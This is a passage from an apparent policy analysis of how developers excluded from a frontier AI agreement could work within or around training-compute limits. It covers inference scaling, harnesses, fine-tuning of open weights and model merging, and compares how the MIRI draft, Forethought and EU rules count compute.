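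Finding new methods takes compute too. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. This is a smaller problem for an excluded developer than for the project, since the developer only needs methods that work at the threshold and is allowed to test them there. But it could not find methods that only help larger models. Reasoning training was probably one of these, because it would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. If the next such advance needs a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a developer held to 10^25 could not discover or use it.

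#### Restrictions on research

Unlike the two designs for a joint project, the MIRI draft would restrict outsiders' research. The model shows why the draft's compute limit would not last long without such restrictions. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match an AI system trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the halt. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency triples each year (a = 3) and about two years if a is 20. If the restrictions cut a to 1.2, it would take 34 years.

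Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may have to expand over time. Even then, some gains would be hard to prevent, since firms could still learn a good deal about better data by running the models they already had. If governments added similar restrictions to a joint project and the restrictions worked, a_o would fall towards 1. Outsiders would then stop improving, and the lag would grow by one year every year.

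### Lowering the threshold

A fixed threshold allows stronger models every year. If a is 3, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three years will produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep the strongest lawful model at the same level, governments would have to divide the threshold by a each year. It would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in about two years if a is 3, and in about nine months if a is 20.

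A low limit could soon become outdated, according to forecasts that followed Scher's estimate. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of V3.2 released in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and one of his critics predicted 3 × 10^23. If either forecast was right, a ban on training with more than 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited V3.2-Exp in 2025 but allowed a model with the same score a year later.

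The proposals leave it to the bodies that would run them to decide when to lower the threshold and by how much:

- Hausenloy and colleagues give no schedule for lowering MAGIC's limit.
- Forethought's draft treaty says that its threshold of 10^27 FLOP "might vary over time" with efficiency and with what people learn about AI capabilities. The project itself would decide.
- Scher and colleagues would let their coalition change both thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They would keep the number of governments that must agree to changes small, so that it could act quickly.

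Forethought's version gives the project control over a limit on its own competitors. The treaty requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions but doesn't list changes to the limit among them, so a simple majority would probably be enough. The United States alone would have 52% of the votes. The United States could lower the limit for safety or to protect the project's income, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

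Even a body with no such interest would struggle to pick the right threshold. After two years, a threshold that began at 10^25 FLOP should fall to about 10^24 if a is 3, but to 3 × 10^21 if a is 60. A run of 3 × 10^21 FLOP costs about $4,000 at the rental prices used earlier. Regulators would do better to test what new models can do at each level of compute and adjust the threshold accordingly than to follow a schedule set in advance.

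Lowering the threshold to hold capability constant would also freeze excluded developers where they were, which would affect the lag in the same way as a complete halt to their research. Governments could not keep lowering it indefinitely, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden chips to fail before other controls do. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

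## Can more computing at the time of use make up for less training?

A training limit does not restrict how much computation people use to run the finished model, so an excluded developer could try to make up for less training by running its model longer on each task. This helps, especially where a program can check the answers, but more computation eventually stops helping, and the joint project can do the same with a better model.

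### How a finished model can do more

The simplest way to use more computing at the time of use is to let the model reason for longer. A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one unless the model writes more before it answers. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out intermediate steps and uses each one as input for the next, so it can split a problem into parts and correct earlier mistakes. A 10,000-token answer from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, and training DeepSeek-V3 took more than four billion times as much.

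A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

A scaffold is software around a model that organises its work. A typical scaffold prompts the model for a plan, gives each part of the plan to a fresh copy of the model, runs the code or web searches that the copies request, and returns the results to them. If a program crashes, the scaffold sends back the error message and prompts the model to try again. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an abstract reasoning contest, describes this kind of loop, in which feedback gradually improves the answer to one task, as the defining theme of that year's entries. Some entrants did well with networks of only 7 million parameters and no pre-training.

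### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 50 attempts fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The user still has to find a correct answer among the 50 attempts. If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, a computer can run the tests on every attempt. A user who has no way to check the attempts and picks one at random still has a 5% chance of getting a correct one.

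A checker that makes mistakes removes much of the benefit. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all 50 along with 10% of the wrong ones. It would accept 95 wrong answers, so only about a third of accepted answers would be right, and making more attempts would not raise that share. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, 84% of accepted answers would be right.

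Another option is to take the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If 5% of attempts are right and 20% give the same wrong answer, this method will usually pick the wrong answer, and more attempts make that more likely.

Repeated attempts at a problem can also fail together, which tends to happen when every way to solve it needs a fact or skill that the model lacks. A model that scores 5% on a test with one attempt per problem may always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest, in which case 50 attempts per problem still give 5%. If it instead has a 10% chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and no chance on the other half, 50 attempts per problem raise its score to about 50%.

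Open models' results on UK AISI's simulated company network suggest that more attempts might help some models but not others. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate reliably. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, although UK AISI allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. If the same obstacle stopped it each time, more attempts would not help. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas on a real network the first failed attempt might warn the victim.

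### What extra inference is worth

Researchers usually express the value of extra inference as the amount of training it replaces. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a measure they named the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP scores as well with some improvement as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the gain is C′/C. They calculated it from other researchers' published results, mostly as a lower bound:

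| Method | Type of task | Equivalent increase in training compute | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20× | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to think step by step | Many benchmarks | More than 9× | 10× |
| Making 100 attempts and choosing one with a trained checker | Mathematics | More than 26× | 200× |
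| Running a scaffold that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes (LATS) | Programming | More than 10× | About 80× |

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that uses tools such as a calculator, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests, although OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about twenty times as much compute. The gains apply only to particular tasks, since a calculator doesn't make a model better at translation. Today's models also routinely reason step by step and use tools, so an excluded developer would start with a model that already has many of these gains and could not add them a second time.

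Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much extra inference it takes to replace training. For most language tasks, excluding those that depend on specific facts, they expected that a developer could cut training compute by about 90% by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for each use. For programming problems and formal proofs, where a computer can easily check huge numbers of attempts, they thought 100,000 to a million times as much inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Combining methods of replacing training with inference usually adds less than the sum of their separate gains, because the methods often work in the same way.

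In their experiments with the board game Hex, programs could make up for less training by searching through more possible moves. This stopped working close to perfect play, where a program needed both good training and a long search.

#### Measurements from 2026

Newer data on language models gives a similar rate of exchange. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) combined public test results with estimates of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper estimates that a model trained with 90% less compute needs about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude). But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, so the increase may be somewhat smaller than the paper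 estimates. The increase in FLOP may be smaller still, because smaller models do less arithmetic per token.

More computing at the time of use can make up for less training only up to a point. Among the models from every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. On most of the tests, though, newer models' scores levelled off at a higher number of tokens than older models' scores did.

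The most relevant comparison is between two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below a limit of 10^24, while gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much, which is above it. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, although the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. In general, the larger model gained more from extra tokens on the harder tests. If that holds for other models, letting models on both sides of the limit reason for longer would widen the gap between them on hard problems.

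Two models, each compared at low and high reasoning effort, are weak evidence for that conclusion. The wider data is also sparse, comes mostly from science and mathematics, and doesn't cover repeated attempts, which may be the best method available to an excluded developer.

### How much the surrounding software matters

Better software can sometimes both raise a model's performance and lower its running costs. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next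 and summarised long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the better harness, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Astra did far better with a good memory and no reasoning effort than with only its notes and maximum effort, and the run with the good memory cost slightly less.

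OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

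OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its claim. Part of the gain came from removing a handicap, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning visible. The model also mattered a great deal. With similar settings, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%, though on different sets of games.

An excluded developer could make this kind of improvement without a large training run. Anyone running an open-weight model can see and store all its reasoning and write a harness to suit it. But stronger models may be better at building their own software. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder and programs to handle combat and moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened.

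### The joint project can use the same methods

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for combining training and inference:

E = log10(T) + 0.7 × log10(I)

Here T is training compute, I is the model's inference as a multiple of the usual amount, and E is the resulting capability, expressed in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the project and an excluded developer both multiply their inference by 100, each gains 1.4 orders of magnitude and the gap between them stays the same.

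The earlier model of the lag compared an excluded developer held to 10^25 FLOP with a project that trained with fifty times as much. That is a shortage of log10(50), or 1.7, orders of magnitude in training compute, and dividing by 0.7 gives about 2.4 orders of magnitude in inference. To close the gap, the developer would need about 270 times as much inference per task as the project. If the project's training compute then grew fivefold a year, that multiple would have to grow tenfold a year, to 2,700 after one year and 27,000 after two. The developer's model would probably stop benefiting from extra tokens long before that.

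The project would probably also have more chips. *Scaling inference*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even if two countries had the same frontier model, the one with more chips and electricity could get more out of it. Chips may also be scarce, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

An excluded developer might still match the project's public products on a small number of tasks by spending heavily on inference for them. Villalobos and Atkinson expect companies to keep inference low in products with many users, and to save the more capable, expensive settings for internal use and a few customers. The project's own staff might therefore still have something much better.

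### When extra inference favours the outsider

Extra inference helps an excluded developer most when customers need work of a certain standard and no better. Once an open-weight model reaches that standard, customers can choose on price. UK AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so a customer could run V4 Pro 44 times for the price of one Opus run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that the open models could already do reliably.

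Even a 270-fold increase in token use can be affordable when tokens are cheap. If the project's model used 10,000 tokens on a task, the excluded developer's would use 2.7 million. At the average price per token in UK AISI's network exercise, that would cost about $1.24 with GLM-5.2 and three cents with V4 Pro. The real cost would probably be higher, because the models read rather than wrote many of the tokens in that exercise, and providers usually charge less for reading. A dollar or two is very little to pay for fixing a fault that would take a programmer an afternoon, but far too much for a chatbot's reply.

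Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At 100 tokens a second, a single 2.7-million-token line of reasoning would take seven and a half hours. Running many shorter attempts at once avoids the wait, but the user then needs a way to recognise the right answer. Formal mathematics and software with good tests therefore suit a barred firm much better than legal advice or business strategy, where checking an answer can take an expert nearly as long as writing one.

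Ord draws the opposite conclusion about open weights. A developer pays for training once, but users pay for inference every time, so he argues that open-weight models become much less attractive if they need a lot of inference. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, another version of the argument, says only that inference scaling would "somewhat lower the importance of open-weight models". Ord compares these models with one that reached the same capability through pre-training. Under a training ban, no excluded developer could lawfully make that model, so users would have to choose between an open model with high running costs and whatever the project was willing to sell them. Users whom the project refused to serve might accept the high running costs.

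### What this does to a training threshold

If inference can replace training, a lawful model may do the work of a banned one. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 after its users multiply inference by 10,000. His formula gives a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude, which he rounds up to 3.

Ruiloba Portilla considers this outcome less likely, and concludes that training thresholds remain useful. The two give nearly the same rate of exchange. Ord's figure of 0.7 implies that it takes 1.43 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training, and Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is 1.4. They disagree about how much training inference can replace. Ord accepts that many methods stop working beyond some amount of inference, but expects laboratories to raise that limit, and notes that OpenAI ran o3 with 10,000 times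 as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. But o3 was one of the strongest models of its time. The data so far suggest that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP couldn't use that much computation, at least in a single line of reasoning.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count inference, and cites Lennart Heim's work on inference compute in its account of the dispute. Heim and Leonie Koessler describe training compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk. A filter can be useful even if it misses some of what a model will later do, provided that officials then test the models it catches. A ban has no such second step, so it matters more if a model just below the limit becomes much stronger with more inference compute.

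Counting inference would also change what the law regulates. A regulator can measure a model's training compute once, but the amount of inference depends on what each user does with the model, which nobody can know when the developer publishes the weights. Ord considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover nearly every recent model of that size. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest a safety margin, so that restrictions start below the level of capability regulators fear.

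#### Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. Ord explains how Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. For each move, the program used its network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which gave better moves than the network could choose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves, which improved the next search, and repeated the cycle. A developer could do something similar with a language model by generating many programs or proofs, keeping the ones that pass a check and training the next model on them.

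As with Kimi K3's teacher models, it matters whether the computation used to generate training data counts towards the training limit. If it doesn't, a developer could use far more computation than the limit allows to prepare data and still make a lawful final run. Ruiloba Portilla takes this risk more seriously than the risk from long reasoning after release, though public data can't show whether laboratories run the full cycle. Generating the data is getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has fallen by a median of about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold by another method that leaves out an outlier.

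### Limits on computing speed

The speed limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* can restrict inference as well as training. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the lower levels at which licensing or monitoring would begin:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring from | Ban from |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s | 10^19 FLOP per second, about 10,000 H100s |
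| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s | 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s |

These limits still allow a lot of use. Suppose each task takes 2.7 million tokens, the model is the size of DeepSeek-V3, and the chips average 10% of their maximum speed because generating one token at a time leaves them waiting for data. Sixteen H100s could finish about 680 tasks a day. A cluster just below the licensing level in *A Narrow Path* could finish about 4,300, and one just below the ban about 430,000. Such limits would hardly affect a hospital or an engineering firm, but they would constrain a company that served millions of people from one site.

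That company could probably spread the work over several sites. Training needs fast connections between chips, but Ord points out that inference is much easier to divide between locations. A limit on each cluster's computing speed would therefore restrict training more than inference, unless governments also counted all of a company's chips together.

The MIRI draft does not cap inference in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose to control training partly because controls on inference would be more invasive, and they warn that new methods that use inference much more effectively could undermine their agreement. Outside those facilities, memory might limit users more than computing speed does. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, so running the full model on H100s would require a monitored site.

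A fixed limit on speed would also weaken over time, because chips and software get more useful work out of each operation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a cluster limited to the same number of operations per second could do nearly 80% more work a year later.

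## Could outside developers build on models already released?

An agreement could stop new training runs but could not take back weights that people already hold. Excluded developers could start from the best open-weight model available when the agreement took effect, train it further within the limits, and combine it with others' versions. This would help them most in the first few years and under the strictest thresholds.

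### The stock of open weights

Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models, both open and closed, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP up to mid-2025. Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models that generate text, images or video and were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that may exceed that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Far more models are adaptations of these. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users were increasingly publishing their own modified versions.

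The available open-weight models have improved since mid-2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 both came out in 2026, and excluded developers get a better starting point with each year that passes without an agreement.

How long that starting point stays useful depends on the threshold. Moonshot AI probably pre-trained Kimi K3 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a ban at 10^24, a developer training from scratch would need a twentyfold gain in efficiency to match Kimi K3. That would take 2.7 years if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it rises twentyfold each year. If the MIRI draft's research restrictions cut the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, it would take 16 years, and open-weight developers would spend most of that time adapting old models. Under a ban at 10^25, new models could overtake Kimi K3 within about eight months even if efficiency only triples each year. Under a ban at 10^27, the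 old weights would hardly matter.

### What 10^23 FLOP buys

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement, so a developer could not get the larger allowance of 10^24 FLOP by calling the work a new round of pre-training.

An allowance of 10^23 FLOP goes much further on a model with few active parameters:

| Existing model | Original training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 FLOP as a share of the original | Extra tokens it pays for |
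|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6% | 2.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | 450 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1% | 340 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.3% | 41 billion |

Further training on hundreds of billions of tokens is enough to teach a model a new language or update its knowledge of a field, but not to repair a general lack of knowledge in a model already trained on fifteen trillion.

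Reasoning training is a better use of the allowance, and DeepSeek-R1 shows roughly what it takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating compute from chip use:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed and U the share of that speed it achieves on average. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800 chips, for about 198 hours for the experimental R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1 itself. That makes a total of about a million seconds. An H800 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so

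C = 512 × 10^6 × (9.89 × 10^14) × U ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 × U

At 40% utilisation, the rate assumed earlier for pre-training, the two runs would have taken 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI limit. But reinforcement learning usually achieves much less, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time. At 20% the total would be almost exactly 10^23 FLOP, and at 10% half that.

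Counting tokens gives a lower figure still. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token:

8 × (37 × 10^9) × (5.3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22

This estimate leaves out some overheads and uses a guess for the average length, but R1's reinforcement learning probably fits within 10^23 FLOP. Allowing that much training would allow a large gain in capability. R1 scored seven points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

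An excluded developer should not expect to gain seven more points from today's open models, because V3 had received very little post-training and its successors come with far more. DeepSeek-V3.2, which also descends from V3, scores six points above R1, but by Epoch AI's estimates it used about 9 × 10^23 FLOP more total compute than V3, a difference of nine times the MIRI limit. For V4-Pro, reinforcement learning with 10% of the pre-training compute, a slightly smaller share than DeepSeek used for V3.2, would take close to 10^24 FLOP.

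The limit would affect developers with more modest aims much less. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip time used to turn an existing model into one for Indian languages. The released version took about 53,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, which have the same maximum speed as H100s. More than half of that went on further pre-training, about a third on supervised examples, and only 763 hours on reinforcement learning. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the MIRI draft's limit. This excludes discarded runs, experiments and text translation, which might push the total over the limit if an agreement counted them.

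### How model merging works

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one, with little or no further training. In the simplest method, a developer takes a weighted average of each parameter:

θ = w1 × θ1 + w2 × θ2

Here θ1 and θ2 are the values of the same parameter in two models, and the weights w1 and w2 add up to 1.

A second method works with the changes that fine-tuning made. If θ0 is a parameter's value in the base model and θ1 its value after fine-tuning, the change is

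τ1 = θ1 − θ0

The full list of these changes, one for every parameter, is a task vector. A developer can add several task vectors to the base model:

θ = θ0 + λ1 × τ1 + λ2 × τ2

The numbers λ1 and λ2 set how strongly each skill is applied. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a version trained for mathematics and 0.47 in one trained for programming. Training changed it by +0.08 and −0.03. With both λ set to 1, the merged value is 0.55. Setting both to one half gives 0.525, the same as the average of the two versions.

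The two changes in this example go in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out. TIES merging, a 2023 method, is designed to reduce this interference in three steps. It first resets the smallest changes in each model to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise. For each parameter, it then calculates whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease. Finally, it averages only the changes that go in that direction. In the example the increase is larger, so TIES leaves out the programming model's −0.03 and the merged value is 0.58.

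Choosing the weights by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated the search in 2024 with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm generates many merging recipes, tests the resulting models on sample problems, keeps the best recipes and varies them to make the next generation. The recipes can use different weights in different layers, or pass text through layers taken from several models in turn.

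Developers can also join separately trained models without averaging all their parameters. Meta researchers published one such method in 2024. They made copies of a small Llama model and trained each on a different subject. They then used the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, averaged the remaining parameters, and briefly trained the combined model to choose which experts to use for each token. Separate groups can train the copies, and each group needs fast connections only among its own chips, which would suit several small firms working together.

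### What merging has achieved

In its best-known result, Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. None of the three was good at both Japanese and mathematics. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, while the best of the original three solved 30%.

More recent work has compared merging with a harder baseline, a single model trained on all the data at once. *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* (2025) introduces Hi-Merging, which prunes and rescales each model's changes, first across the whole model and then layer by layer. On question-answering tests, Hi-Merging beat both earlier merging methods and models trained on several datasets together. If this holds more widely, separate developers could sometimes do as well by merging their models as by pooling their data, which firms are often unwilling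 to share.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to use merging during post-training. One method divides the training examples among several copies of a model and merges the copies afterwards, which reduces the loss of general ability that often comes with learning to follow instructions. Another trains one copy on worked examples and a second on people's preferences between answers, then merges the two. In a third, an average of two fine-tuned models can beat older methods that average many more. Large developers also use merging. Meta, for example, averaged models trained on different versions of its data when it made Llama 3.

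However, models usually need to share a base model to be merged. When two developers fine-tune the same base model, most parameters keep roughly the same role in both versions, so values between the two still make a working model. Two models trained from scratch may store the same skill in different parameters, and averaging them usually produces a model that doesn't work. Hi-Merging has this limitation and can merge only two models at a time. An excluded developer could therefore merge two versions of DeepSeek-V3, but could not average DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K3, which also has a different number of parameters.

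There is also less evidence about merging models trained with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most. According to *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), researchers have based their explanations of why merging works almost entirely on models fine-tuned on worked examples. The paper argues that reinforcement learning reduces conflicts between tasks. If so, merging would be more useful to excluded developers, who could divide reasoning training among themselves and combine the results.

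Even so, merging mostly recombines skills that the parents already have. The model in the Japanese mathematics result, for example, inherited both its Japanese and its mathematical skill from its parents. If no open-weight model can carry out a long network attack or a week of unsupervised programming, merging such models is unlikely to produce one that can. Merging can add a specialist's skill to a general model with little compute, and it may save small developers from repeating each other's work. There is no good evidence that it can replace a much larger pre-training run.

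### Which compute should count?

Averaging two models of DeepSeek-V3's size takes about 2 trillion operations, roughly as many as the model needs to write 27 tokens. A compute limit that counted only these operations would never restrict merging. Drafters of an agreement would have to decide whether a merged model's total also includes the compute used to train the original models.

The MIRI draft does not settle whether outside developers could combine released models. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other methods of search or learning. An evolutionary search for a good way to combine models seems to qualify, and so does the final training of joined experts. Simply averaging models with weights fixed in advance probably doesn't. Either way, the draft's limits apply to each run rather than to the model, and its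 definitions contain no rule for adding up the runs behind a model.

The same gap affects repeated post-training. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model would each be below the limit but would total nine times the limit. Inspectors could withhold approval case by case, but a cumulative limit would be clearer for both sides.

The European Commission has had to write such rules already, in order to decide which models exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It counts the compute behind the model:

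| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the parents of a merged model | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that a developer starts from | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Generating data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No |
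| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

Under the Commission's approach, a firm that trains a published model further must add the first developer's FLOP to its own. Both designs for a joint project leave open whether it would have to. Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from nine teacher models, so under the Commission's rules only the computation used to generate the teachers' answers counts towards the final model, and only if those answers are private. If Moonshot had merged the nine models instead, the computation used to train them would count. Under a ban, that difference would encourage developers to distil models they might otherwise have merged.

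Compute is also hard to count when merged models share an ancestor. Suppose four firms each fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 with 10^23 FLOP and then merge their versions. Adding up the compute behind each version, including DeepSeek's original run each time, gives about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. Counting the original run once gives 3.7 × 10^24, well below it. The Commission's guidelines do not address this case explicitly, but counting the original run once makes more sense because DeepSeek performed it only once.

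Under a separate Commission rule, developers who modify someone else's model take on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. The limit is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is eleven times the MIRI limit, and about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission admits that few modifications currently exceed the limit. Gomes criticises the rule because some of the most dangerous changes to a model need almost no compute.

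The choice of rule can decide whether a project is legal. Suppose a firm wants to train DeepSeek-V3 further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP:

| Rule | Amount compared with the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 ban, counting only the new run | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Allowed |
| 10^24 ban, counting everything behind the model | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| MIRI post-training limit of 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
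| European one-third rule | 15% of the original | Allowed, with no new duties as a provider |

A cumulative rule works badly with a low threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 10^24 FLOP, so a cumulative rule with that threshold would forbid even a hospital's small adjustments to the model. MAGIC would face this problem at its suggested threshold. The MIRI draft avoids it by giving old models a separate allowance, and an agreement could make that allowance cumulative from the day the agreement took effect. No known open-weight model comes close to the Intelsat plan's threshold of 10^27 FLOP, so a cumulative rule would do little harm there.

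The EU's rules also allow for more uncertainty than a ban could. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure, and its guidelines are not binding, although it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If a developer modifying a model can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model's training took, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. A developer who guesses wrong in Europe may have to file some paperwork or pay a fine, but under a ban the same mistake could make the model itself illegal. Developers would therefore need reliable records of where their weights came from, and many of the two million models on Hugging Face may not have them.

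## Would barred firms turn to open release, and who would pay for it?

A ban on frontier training could lead some firms to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed. A firm that may no longer compete at the frontier still has researchers and chips. It might decide that the best remaining use for them is to train a strong model below the threshold and give it away. If enough firms did so, a ban meant to control the spread of powerful AI could speed it up. This displacement argument depends on four premises:

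1. Excluded developers keep skilled staff and enough chips to train strong models below the threshold.
2. Publishing the weights serves them better than anything else they could do with those models.
3. They can pay for it year after year.
4. The resulting open models are more capable than the ones people would have had without the ban.

### Would excluded developers keep their staff and chips?

Neither design for a joint project involves confiscating chips or making researchers change jobs. A leading laboratory left out of MacAskill's project would start out with experienced staff and very large data centres.

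Firms can also improve a model substantially without a larger pre-training run. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 and differs only in a month of additional post-training. Z.ai says this raised the model's completion rate on real coding projects by more than half, though on a test Z.ai designed. The company also runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, so it depends less on American suppliers than it used to. That claim covers only running models, which is easier on such chips than training them.

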